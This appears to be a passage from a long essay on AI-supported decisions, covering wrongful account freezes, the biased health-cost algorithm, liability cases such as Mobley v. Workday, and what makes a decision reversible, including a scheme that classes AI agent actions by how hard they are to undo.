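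Liability closes the gap most directly. If the bank had to pay £200 to every customer whose account it wrongly froze, its cheapest threshold would rise from 1 percent to 29 percent. In practice, many people never claim because claiming takes time and effort. If one wronged customer in ten gets the £200, a wrongful freeze costs the bank £25 on average, and its threshold rises only to about 5 percent.

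A British case shows how much time and financial support it can take to challenge a loss of access. Pa Edrissa Manjang, who is Black, delivered meals for Uber Eats and had to photograph himself in the app to prove that he was the account holder. In 2021 he lost access to the app, and with it his work there, after Uber told him that the photographs did not match. He brought a discrimination claim with funding from his union and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator. Uber settled for an undisclosed sum in March 2024, about three years after he lost access. It denied that automated face verification was the reason for what it called a temporary loss of access, and because the case was settled, no tribunal ruled on whether the software was biased.

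None of this shows how common over-flagging is, and a high proportion of false flags does not prove that it is happening. Even at the 29 percent threshold, about 71 of every 100 flags just above the line are false, yet freezing still costs less in total when everyone's losses are counted. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a model that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a test on 38,455 hospital stays, about 88 percent of its alerts were false. It also missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, so the main problem was that the model was weak, and a higher threshold would have made it miss more. An organisation that wants to know whether it over-flags has to estimate what its errors cost outsiders, which its own accounts will not show.

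### A model that predicted cost instead of need

The threshold formula also assumes that a score means the same thing for everyone. The best-known counterexample comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that helped choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

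The researchers had records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling patients with scores above the 55th. The researchers also had diagnoses, laboratory results and bills, so they could compare the scores with how ill the patients were and how much their care cost.

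At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent. A Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score because the algorithm's designers had trained it to predict health care costs, assuming that people who need more care cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 percent more active illnesses than White patients, but their care cost only 12 percent more.

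The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups, so checking its accuracy on costs would not have revealed the problem. Sick Black patients bore the error by missing out on extra care. Since a percentile cut-off selects a fixed share of patients, healthier people took their places. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, without changing the number of people in the programme.

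The manufacturer later repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered nearly 3.7 million patients according to Becker's Hospital Review. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with comparable scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. This version reduced bias by 84 percent according to HealthExec, or 86 percent according to Chicago Booth.

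Researchers have also developed ways to find a bad target sooner. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method called AEquity on the same problem. Using data on only 1,024 patients, 3 percent of those available, the method could compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as targets and pick the least biased. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) points out that the original finding concerns only one algorithm at one medical centre, but the general lesson does not depend on the exact percentages. A model trained on an organisation's own spending learns to predict that organisation's costs, so it can overlook patients who need care but cost the organisation nothing because they never receive it.

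### Blame on the person who signed

The hospital's doctors still had a say in many of the enrolments. They may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect years of too little treatment, so it would be odd to hold them responsible for trusting the score. Yet people often blame whoever was most directly involved in the decision.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) analysed several well-known accidents involving automated systems, and the press coverage of them, in *Moral Crumple Zones*. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over what the system did. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that instead of protecting the driver, as a car's crumple zone does, a moral crumple zone protects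 the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. People can end up in this position by accident or by design.

Suppose the bank's software recommends 300 freezes a day and one analyst has to approve or refuse each one. The analyst has about a minute and a half per case, sees the score but not the reasons for it, and must write an explanation for every refusal. When the café owner's staff go unpaid, the record shows the name of the analyst who approved the freeze, but not the manager who set the threshold and the workload. Disciplining the analyst would leave the threshold and workload unchanged, and the next analyst would make the same mistakes.

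The Australian aged-care delegates are in an even weaker position because they cannot change the algorithm's result. Clinicians' control over the sepsis alerts was limited in a less obvious way. Each clinician could accept or ignore an alert, but they saw alerts one patient at a time and could not know that the model missed most cases across the hospital. They therefore lacked the information to know when to disagree with it.

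Elish's evidence comes from case studies, mostly of dramatic accidents, so it shows that blame can fall this way but not how often it does in banks or recruitment offices. Not every person who signs off a decision is a scapegoat, either. For example, a call handler who hears a man describe chest pain and closes the call anyway has made their own mistake. To assign blame fairly, an investigator needs to know what the person could see, how long they had to decide, whether they could change the outcome, and what would have happened to them if they had changed it.

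An employer can also shift blame onto its software. According to Mills, Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026.

### The vendor's liability in *Mobley v. Workday*

Employers in the rest of the United States are also liable for discrimination in their own hiring. Derek Mobley's lawsuit is about whether Workday, which supplies hiring software, can be liable too. His lawyers first argued that Workday was an employment agency, but the court rejected this because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. As the law firm Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, the court did accept that Workday could be an "agent" of the employers, because they had plausibly handed it part of their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. On that theory, a vendor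 can be liable for what its tool does even though the employer makes the hire.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim as a group, called a collective. Mobley had met what Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called a "low bar" by alleging that Workday had a single policy of using AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined.

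In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, which is when a neutral-looking practice hits one group harder. Two federal appeals courts have agreed, but the district court hearing Mobley's case reached the opposite conclusion in 2017, as HR Dive reports. Workday also argued that California's anti-discrimination law does not cover its screening of applicants who live and seek jobs outside the state. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let the California claims proceed, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026).

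The latest dispute is about whether the applicants can sue together. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Workday argues that the three features at issue came from two different companies and used different training data. It also argues that, for the overwhelming majority of people in the collective, no evidence shows that its AI scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged does not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

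Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence for either side because most job applications end that way with or without the features. A useful test would compare how often similar applicants succeeded in each case. The argument about missing evidence is more serious for the plaintiffs, but anyone in their position would have trouble getting that evidence, since an applicant who receives a standard rejection cannot tell whether software produced it.

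Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins the first, the 15,000 claims will become individual lawsuits. Few people can afford to sue over a single job application, so applicants would then bear most of the losses from any wrongful rejections.

### Defective software in European law

The European Union will soon hold vendors liable for some errors without proof of fault. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use through the cloud. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect. The new rules will apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to a European Parliament summary. Products already on the market will stay under the 1985 rules.

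The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells the system under its own name. A manufacturer remains liable for faults caused by later updates or continued machine learning, if these are within its control. When a defective component causes the damage, the injured person can claim against both the component's maker and the company that built it into the final product. No contract can exclude or limit this liability.

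However, the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that was not solely for professional use, and loss of data that was not for professional use at all. It does not cover financial loss alone, privacy violations or discrimination. The man with the heart attack could have a claim against the maker of defective triage software if the delay injured him. The café owner could not recover lost business under the directive, and an applicant in Mobley's position could not use it to claim for discrimination. The locked-out engineer would have no claim for lost hours, but a household might have one if defective security software delayed the repair and the water then made someone ill.

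When the only loss is financial, contracts therefore still largely determine who pays. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with the terms of the American bank JPMorgan, under which the client bears losses caused by an AI agent.

A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove that someone was at fault. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, courts would have presumed a causal link between an AI system and the damage unless the defendant disproved it. They could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. These powers would have addressed the problem seen in Workday's filings, where the person complaining lacks the records needed to prove the complaint.

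The European Commission formally withdrew its AI liability proposal in October 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). A year later, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and centre-right members replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is enough (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). For now, Europeans who lose money or a job opportunity because of a faulty AI system have to rely on national liability law, discrimination and data protection law, or their contracts.

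## What it means for a decision to be reversible

A court can make a company pay for a wrong decision, but the payment may still leave the injured person far worse off than a correct decision would have. Reversibility is a separate question, and organisations often answer it too quickly. For example, a bank may call a freeze on a café owner's account reversible because an analyst can lift it with one click, even though lifting it does not pay the staff whose wages were due during the freeze.

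### Two meanings of irreversible loss

In one sense, every loss is irreversible because time runs in one direction, as the legal scholar Sunstein notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never get the afternoon back. By that standard, the half minute the engineer spends typing a second password is irreversible too, and we could no longer use the word to separate trivial decisions from grave ones.

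Sunstein argues that people who worry about irreversible harm usually have one of two narrower ideas in mind. One is lost flexibility, when a choice removes an option that people might later want once they know more. For example, an employer that deletes all the applications its software rejected cannot reconsider them if the software turns out to be faulty. Economists call the benefit of keeping an option open its option value.

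The other idea is the loss of something unique. Sunstein's examples include species, beaches and friendships, which people do not value in the way they value money. Their value is still finite, since people will give up only so much to protect them. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) applied both ideas to medicine and public health, where they are easy to tell apart. A patient who loses an eye because triage software ranked the case too low has lost something unique, whether or not new information would have arrived later.

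Whether a decision is reversible also depends on which of its effects matter, so an assessor has to specify those first. Suppose a bank holds a payment to a supplier from ten o'clock until noon on a Tuesday, and the invoice is not due until Friday. The bank cannot undo the delay, but it can still make sure the supplier gets the money on time.

### A definition with three blanks

A decision is reversible if a stated party can, within a stated time, return what the decision affected to the state it would have been in without the decision. Changing the record of the decision is not enough. Anyone who uses this definition has to specify the effects, the party and the time.

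Reversing an error means bringing about the situation that would have existed without it, which may differ from the situation before it. Suppose the bank freezes the café owner's account on Wednesday and discovers the mistake on Monday. Restoring Wednesday's balance would erase the weekend's takings and leave the staff unpaid. The bank has to bring the account to the balance it would have had on Monday, with the takings deposited and the wages paid.

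The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, calls a change irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. But many researchers don't define the term. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 papers that relied on the concept and found that about three quarters never defined it. A software vendor that advertises "fully reversible" actions without giving a deadline also leaves the term undefined.

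### The record and the effects

The record of a decision is usually the easiest part to reverse. An administrator at the water company can restore the engineer's permissions in a minute, and the security log will then show a closed false alarm. But if the engineer was locked out for six hours, the pump stood idle for that time, and some households may have had no water. In hiring, a recruiter can change an applicant's status from "rejected" to "under review", but that does not reopen the job if someone else has already accepted it.

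Changed records are easier to count than reversed effects. A bank can report that it lifted 95 percent of wrongful freezes, but to learn how often it reversed their effects, it would have to ask the customers what happened while their accounts were frozen.

Stopping a system is also different from undoing what it has done. *Reversible Experiments* (Bergen, 2015) treats a technology as reversible only if people can both stop using it and undo its undesirable consequences. If a faulty update makes the bank's model freeze 3,000 accounts in one morning, switching the model off at noon prevents further freezes, but the 3,000 accounts stay frozen until someone reopens them. By then, some customers will have missed payments.

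Stopping can be hard as well. Bergen's example is the burial of highly radioactive waste deep underground, which the United States chose as its preferred method decades ago. The country has no working repository for civil waste of this kind, but Bergen argues that it has committed to the method so many times, through official decisions, laws and research budgets, that switching to another would be difficult at best. He concedes that nobody can prove this, because no realistic alternative exists to test it. Similar commitments could plausibly make much smaller systems hard to abandon. For example, a health line that dismisses its experienced call handlers after buying triage software can cancel the contract within a month, but will need far longer to rebuild the team.

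### Restoration and compensation

Restoration brings back the earlier state, while compensation gives something of value for a loss that nobody can restore. Bergen ranks four ways of dealing with bad consequences by how close each comes to undoing them. A wrongful freeze can illustrate all four.

- **Remediation** removes the source of the problem and lets the system recover by itself. The bank lifts the freeze within the hour, and the waiting payments go out automatically.
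- **Reconstruction** also removes the source, but someone has to rebuild what it damaged. Bank staff resend each failed payment and ask a credit agency to delete a missed instalment.
- **Containment** leaves the source in place and shields people from it. The bank keeps the freeze while it investigates but lends the owner enough to cover the wages.
- **Compensation** accepts the damage and pays for it, perhaps with £200 and an apology.

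Bergen recommends using them in that order, so that each deals with what the one before it could not. Money is the main case in which restoration and compensation are nearly the same. If the bank wrongly takes £200 from a customer and returns it the next day along with any charges, the customer has lost almost nothing. But if the customer needed the money that night, returning it doesn't cover the loss.

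Compensating someone for a loss does not always replace what they lost. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, borrow an example from another writer: a loaf of bread may compensate someone for losing a glass of water, but it is no substitute if that person is thirsty. They add that whether a substitute exists depends on why the person valued the thing. An equally paid job elsewhere may replace the one an applicant missed because of the software if they mainly needed wages, but not if they applied because the workplace was near a disabled parent.

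Outsiders may be unable to judge whether a remedy was enough. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts this as one way a loss can be irreparable. An organisation that decides by itself that £200 is an adequate remedy is judging for someone who may disagree.

### In practice, and for whom

The climate researcher Timothy Lenton, whom Buhr and colleagues quote, warns that a change can be reversible in principle but not in practice. Software that revokes access usually has a command for restoring it, but the command is of no use at two in the morning if the only authorised administrator is asleep and the locked-out engineer cannot log in to the help desk. Sunstein similarly observes that many losses lie on a continuum, and that the practical question is often how much it would take to reverse them. An organisation can test this, for instance by timing how long staff take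 to restore a locked-out employee's access on a Sunday, including the time the employee spends reaching someone.

How hard a decision is to undo also depends on the party concerned. Pols and Romijn argue that a change is only ever irreversible for a particular person or group. A government can repeal a law that an individual citizen cannot. When Tanzania's government leases land to a foreign investor for 99 years, the country may get the land back, but the farmers who used it will be dead by then. Under Pols and Romijn's definition, a change is irreversible for a party only if its effects will probably last for that party's lifetime. That definition suits land and laws but would miss most of the harm in fraud control, where a two-week freeze might ruin a café whose owner lives for another forty years.

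Who can reverse a decision is especially important for AI-supported decisions because the organisation and the decision subject rarely have the same powers. The bank can lift the freeze in a second, but the owner can only telephone, wait and explain. For the owner, the freeze is irreversible until someone at the bank agrees to act. Occasionally the subject has more power. A caller whom the health line ranked too low can go straight to an emergency department, though he will do so only if he doubts the ranking, while the health line may not know that anything is wrong.

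### Three requirements for exact restoration

Software engineers have recently turned these ideas into rules for AI agents. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly:

1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The party that would undo the action already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
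3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An agent that revokes the engineer's access could fail all three. It may remove the engineer from forty user groups without saving the list. It may have permission to remove people from groups but not to add them. The maintenance contractor may have seen that the engineer's account was disabled and cancelled the night's work.

The third requirement is the hardest to meet for decisions about people. A draft file can stay private for days, but a rejection or a freeze takes effect by reaching someone outside the organisation, who then acts on it. Exact restoration is therefore possible mostly before the decision reaches anyone, or shortly afterwards. Even the three requirements together are not quite enough. In tests on files and databases, Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring an old version could erase a colleague's later work,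 which is another reason to aim for the state that would have existed without the decision.

They sort the actions an agent can take into five classes. The examples in the last column apply their criteria to the bank, the employer and the water company.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for an agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act alone | Reading an account's payment history |
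| R1, restorable | The three requirements above | Act, then notify someone | Adding a private note to an application, with the old version saved |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited and predictable cost, that leads to an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Booking a courier whom the bank can cancel for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Revoking the engineer's access |
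| R4, irreversible | Nothing will recall or compensate for it | Never act alone | Sending an applicant's medical details to a stranger |

The scheme puts all changes to access in R3, so even a one-minute lockout needs approval. Its classes measure recovery rather than severity, so a private note that can be restored can still harm someone if a recruiter relies on it before it is restored.

Assigning the classes was difficult. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels, with help from AI, for 536 tools that agents can use. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them and gave ratings for 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were harder to undo and six were easier. Of the 31 tools labelled restorable in the draft, Sufi kept that label for one and moved 15 to compensable, ten to hard to recover and five to irreversible.

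These figures do not measure how accurate the labels are. The reviewer was a co-author, and for 139 of the ratings he approved an AI system's suggestions in batches. No second person rated the tools independently. The sample included every tool with an R1 or R2 label, so it was not representative of the whole list. The paper also attributes some of the disagreement to different assumptions, such as whether an automatic notification counts as an outsider seeing the change.

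At the two ends of the scale, R0 and R4, 58 of 68 ratings matched the draft, compared with only 17 of 80 in the three middle classes. Reading a file and publishing a secret are easy to classify, but actions that someone might be able to undo are harder. An organisation that relies on an "undo" label for such an action should check the assumptions behind it about saved data, authority and outsiders.

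### How reversibility runs out

Underground waste disposal becomes harder to reverse with every step, because each step builds on the ones before it and adds to the cost of going back, as Bergen explains. Workers seal the containers in place, then fill the tunnels, and finally close the site, perhaps a century after the first container went in.

Freezing an account also becomes less reversible within a fortnight. The bank can lift the freeze with the same click on any day, but doing so restores less as time passes. On Wednesday afternoon, the bank can release the payment and the supplier will notice nothing. After Friday, the staff have gone without wages, and some are overdrawn themselves. A week later, the supplier has sold the goods to someone else. By the end of the month, the cook may have found another job.

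The earlier calculation of expected harm assumed that the bank could repair 75 percent of the wrongful freezes it noticed in time, but that share depends on how quickly the bank lifts them. Suppose it can repair 95 percent of the freezes it lifts within a day but only 35 percent of those it lifts later. If it lifts two thirds of them within a day, it can repair 75 percent overall. If a backlog means it lifts only one third within a day, it can repair only 55 percent. With 80 percent of wrongful freezes still noticed, the average unrecovered harm rises from £80 to £112 per freeze, even though the model and its errors are unchanged. A claim that a decision is reversible therefore needs to include the time within which it can be reversed.

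### Five hard cases

An employer discovers that its software wrongly rejected an applicant for a job that someone else now holds. It could dismiss the new employee, but that would move the harm to a person who did nothing wrong, so the rejection is irreversible for that post. But the applicant probably lost only a chance at the job. If the recruiter interviewed five people, an interview gave each of them roughly a one in five chance. A warehouse that hires for the same role every month can restore nearly all of that chance by interviewing the applicant for the next vacancy, while a theatre that appoints an artistic director once in ten years cannot. Even the warehouse has to act before the applicant has given up or moved away.

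A bank freezes a tenant's account and reopens it three days after the rent was due. The tenant pays, and the bank refunds the late fee. Whether this undoes the freeze depends on the landlord. If the landlord accepts the money and forgets the matter, the tenant ends up close to where they would have been without the freeze. If the landlord has begun to evict the tenant, the bank has no authority to stop the eviction. The bank can truthfully call the freeze reversible only for the effects it controls, which may be the least important ones.

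Suppose software at a health line sends a patient's file to the wrong employer. The sender can delete the message, but a manager who has read the diagnosis still knows it. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy, because restoring a backup doesn't make people forget. The rule is worth keeping, even though it looks too strict for a message deleted before anyone opens it, because the sender can seldom prove that nobody did. The type of information matters too, since a company can make a leaked password harmless by replacing it before anyone uses it, while a patient has no way to replace a medical history.

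Suppose triage software ranks a cancer referral as routine, and a doctor notices the error six weeks later. The clinic can correct the record and arrange an urgent appointment that day. If the tumour has not changed, the treatment and outlook may be the same as they would have been without the delay, though the patient has had six weeks of untreated symptoms or worry. If the tumour has spread, nothing can restore the patient's earlier condition. Often nobody can tell which happened with a particular patient, because no one examined them six weeks ago. But doctors can estimate how long a delay has to be before it changes outcomes for a class of patients, and the clinic should treat the decision as irreversible from that point.

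The water company's security software also controls its doors. It flags the engineer's badge as suspicious and locks the control room with the engineer inside. On a quiet night this is a nuisance, and a guard can open the door in five minutes. During a fire, five minutes may be too long. The action, the software and the guard's powers are the same in both situations, but in a fire there is less time to reverse the decision. The engineer, who most needs to reverse it, also has no way to do so. A handle that always opens the door from the inside would let the engineer get out, however badly the software judged the badge.

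### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, a decision that was partly reversible. Between 2004 and 2019 it stopped their payments and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes because of the smallest mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Many fell into debt. Some lost their homes or marriages, and child protection services took some of their children into care.

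Algorithms played a limited part. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that from 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for risk, and that foreign nationality could raise the score. Officials then checked the applications with the highest scores, but could not see what had produced the scores. The model thus influenced who came under scrutiny, but the demand for full repayment came from the law and the way officials applied it, and the wrongful demands had begun years before the model existed. The model also did not decide to remove any child, since a judge had to authorise compulsory removals.

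A government can correct a debt even years later, though it may send some of the money to the wrong people. The state returned money on a large scale, paying €30,000 or more to each parent it recognised as a victim. Officials reportedly paid such sums to at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026).

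Dutch authorities placed 2,090 children from families affected by the childcare benefit scandal in care between 2015 and June 2022, according to Statistics Netherlands. At the end of that period, 645 of them were still not living with their parents or guardians, according to NL Times' *Far more children taken from homes of victims* (2022). Dutch News' *Childcare benefit scandal* (2022) reported that most of the children in an earlier, smaller count had gone home or grown up.

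The number of removals is uncertain. *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), by the independent Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, explains that the statisticians left out formally voluntary placements, some of which parents accepted under threat of a compulsory one. A justice ministry list based on court authorisations contains 3,532 children, but it does not date the removals, so some may have happened before the benefits dispute. Neither count traces how a family first came under suspicion, so neither shows how many removals began with a high risk score.

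It is also hard to tell from numbers alone how far the scandal caused the removals. The committee interviewed 35 children and 64 parents and concluded that in almost all their families, the debts and stress did so much damage that they eventually led to a removal. Families who agreed to talk may not be typical, but the committee also studied case files and found that many families had lived quietly before the demands arrived.

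Some separations did end. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (September 2026) described two sisters, aged 12 and 13, who had recently returned from foster care. Their return did not restore the years they had spent away. One parent told the committee that people can repay debts sooner or later, but "I have lost the time with my son." The committee found that ties between children and parents were often seriously and sometimes irreparably damaged, and that many children never finished their education.

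The Dutch case shows a problem with ranking the reversibility of harms by type. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) ranks eleven kinds of harm by reversibility, based on judgment rather than measurement. Financial harm ranks as the most reversible, and social harm, which includes the loss of family bonds, as the third most reversible. The Dutch demands caused financial harm at first, and correcting them within weeks might have limited the harm to that. Because they were left in place, they went on to cause harm that no later payment could undo.

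The state has been able to offer less as time has passed. By September 2023, 47 percent of the children on the ministry's list were adults, and no court can return an adult to a parent's care. In September 2026 the government promised to reassess a limited number of removal files, which might allow some children to go home, and planned an apology for January 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026). By December the responsible minister was still considering a small trial for the following year. Elianne Zijlstra, a professor at the University of Groningen whose group has been ready to review the files since 2022, said in EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* (2026) that repair becomes more complicated the longer it takes.

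## How much weight irreversibility deserves

If repair gets harder with time, an organisation may do well to pay something now to avoid a mistake it could never undo. Economists have worked out how much to pay and when to pay nothing, starting with decisions about forests.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In the standard example, a public authority must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. If it waits, it can still allow logging next year, but a forest cut down now can't be put back by then. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that the authority should therefore count the lost option as a cost of logging. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

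Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reasoning in a few lines. Let *L* be the future benefit of a logged forest and *P* the future benefit of a preserved one. An authority that waits until it knows both can pick the larger. An authority that decides now can only pick the one with the larger average. Writing E for an average over everything that might happen, the difference between the two is:

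option value = E[max(*L*, *P*)] − max(E[*L*], E[*P*])

The value of being able to wait can never be negative. Suppose a preserved forest is worth 60 for certain, while a logged one will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability. Logging is worth 50 on average, so a decision based on averages preserves the forest and gets 60. Waiting to learn what logging is worth gives 100 half the time and 60 the other half, an average of 80, so the option to wait is worth 20. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used the averages.

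Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* applied the same idea to business. Pindyck had pointed out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1991) that a company usually can't recover the money it invests, but can often delay investing. Suppose a factory costs £1,000 and will earn £100 this year, then either £150 or £50 every year afterwards, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10 percent, building it now is worth £100 on average, while waiting a year and building only if it will earn £150 a year is worth £295. Fisher shows that this model and the forest model are mathematically equivalent.

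*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) turned the idea into a rule for governments, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under it, when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for the option of preventing it later. Sunstein later described this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in.

The argument for waiting before an irreversible decision has three premises. One choice must close off the other, as logging a forest closes off preserving it. Useful information must arrive before the final decision. And that information must be worth more than what is lost by waiting. If any premise is false, irreversibility gives no reason to wait.

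### Holding a £1,000 payment

A customer asks a bank to send £1,000 to a new payee, and the bank's model estimates a 10 percent chance of fraud. If the money reaches a thief, the bank cannot get it back. Blocking a genuine payment costs the customer £120, less than a freeze would, because the rest of the account still works. The bank could also hold the payment for a day while an analyst checks it. The delay costs a genuine customer £15, and the check is right 90 percent of the time for both fraudulent and genuine payments.

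| Choice | Cost if the payment is fraudulent (10%) | Cost if it is genuine (90%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release it now | £1,000 | £0 | £100 |
| Block it now | £0 | £120 | £108 |
| Hold it for a day, then follow the check | £100 | £27 | £34.30 |

The £100 in the last row is the expected loss from the one-in-ten chance that the check passes a fraud. The £27 is £15 for the delay plus £12 for the one-in-ten chance of a wrongful block, which would cost £120. If the bank had only the first two choices, it should release the payment, at an expected cost of £100. Holding the payment reduces the expected cost to £34.30, so the option to wait is worth £65.70.

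All of this value comes from acting on the check's result, which saves £79.20, while the delay costs £13.50. If the bank held the payment for a day and learned nothing, it would face the same choice the next day with an expected cost of £113.50. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against confusing the value of the information, which cannot be negative, with the net benefit of waiting for it, which can. If the payment were for wages and a day's delay cost a genuine customer £100, holding it would cost £110.80, so the bank should release it at once.

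The example also shows how irreversibility can change the decision. Suppose the bank could recover 80 percent of the money it sent to thieves, with every other figure unchanged. Releasing the payment would then cost £20 on average and holding it would cost £26.30, so the bank should release it. The bank should hold the payment if it can't recover the money.

In the position paper *Metis AI*, Li (2026) applies the option-value argument to AI, arguing that systems designed to maximise expected value will commit to irreversible actions too early because they treat each decision as a one-off calculation. This is a fair criticism of a fraud system that can only release or block a payment. But in the table, holding the payment is the best choice on expected cost alone. The bank can fix the problem and still use expected values if it adds waiting to the list of choices and estimates what it would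 learn by waiting.

### How far the argument goes

With the figures in the table, holding the payment is cheapest when the chance of fraud is between about 3 and 48 percent. Below that range, the bank should release the payment even though it cannot undo a mistake. Above it, the bank should block the payment without waiting for the check.

Heyes and Kapur (2023), in *The precautionary principle when project implementation capacity is congestible*, find a similar range for land development. In their model, developing a piece of land brings a benefit *τ* now and *η* later, but destroys a natural resource. The resource is worth *ω* with probability *π* and nothing otherwise, and the planner will learn which by waiting. Being able to wait changes the planner's decision when *π* lies between these two values:

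*τ* / (*ω* − *η*) and (*τ* + *η*) / *ω*

If *τ* is 10, *η* is 50 and *ω* is 100, the range runs from 20 to 60 percent. In that range, a planner who had to choose today would develop the land, but one who can wait should wait. Below 20 percent, even a planner who can wait should develop the land today. The principle therefore makes irreversible actions harder to justify but doesn't rule them out, as Arrow and Fisher said.

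The mathematical result is most reliable for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to release a payment. When a decision-maker can choose any amount, irreversibility doesn't always favour caution, although *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it does more often than economists had recognised.

Waiting is also harder to justify when many decisions are pending at once. Heyes and Kapur show that a planner with limited capacity has a reason to decide earlier than the basic model suggests, because postponed projects compete with new ones for attention. The same would happen at the bank. Suppose each day's delay costs a genuine customer another £15. If a backlog means that the analyst takes five days to reach a payment, holding it costs £88.30, and most of the value of the option to wait is gone. At six days it costs £101.80, more than the cost of releasing the payment unchecked.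 A bank that holds every payment because payments are irreversible can therefore create a backlog long enough to remove the benefit of holding any of them.

### When waiting teaches nothing

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that publishes guidance on cost-benefit analysis, lists the opportunity to learn as a necessary condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. The opportunity to learn can be easy for organisations to overlook, because in the forest example the information simply arrives with time.

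Sometimes information comes only from acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. In such cases, they say, uncertainty strengthens the case for doing at least some of the activity. How much depends on how quickly a small amount of it produces the information.

Hiring is closer to the oil field than to the forest, because an employer who leaves a low-ranked application in a folder for a month learns nothing more about the applicant. Postponing every rejection would only keep applicants waiting. To find out whether the software was wrong, someone has to interview the applicant, set a work test or offer a trial. An employer could interview a few low-ranked applicants for each post. This would take some hours and show how often the ranking misses good people.

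### When delay is the harm

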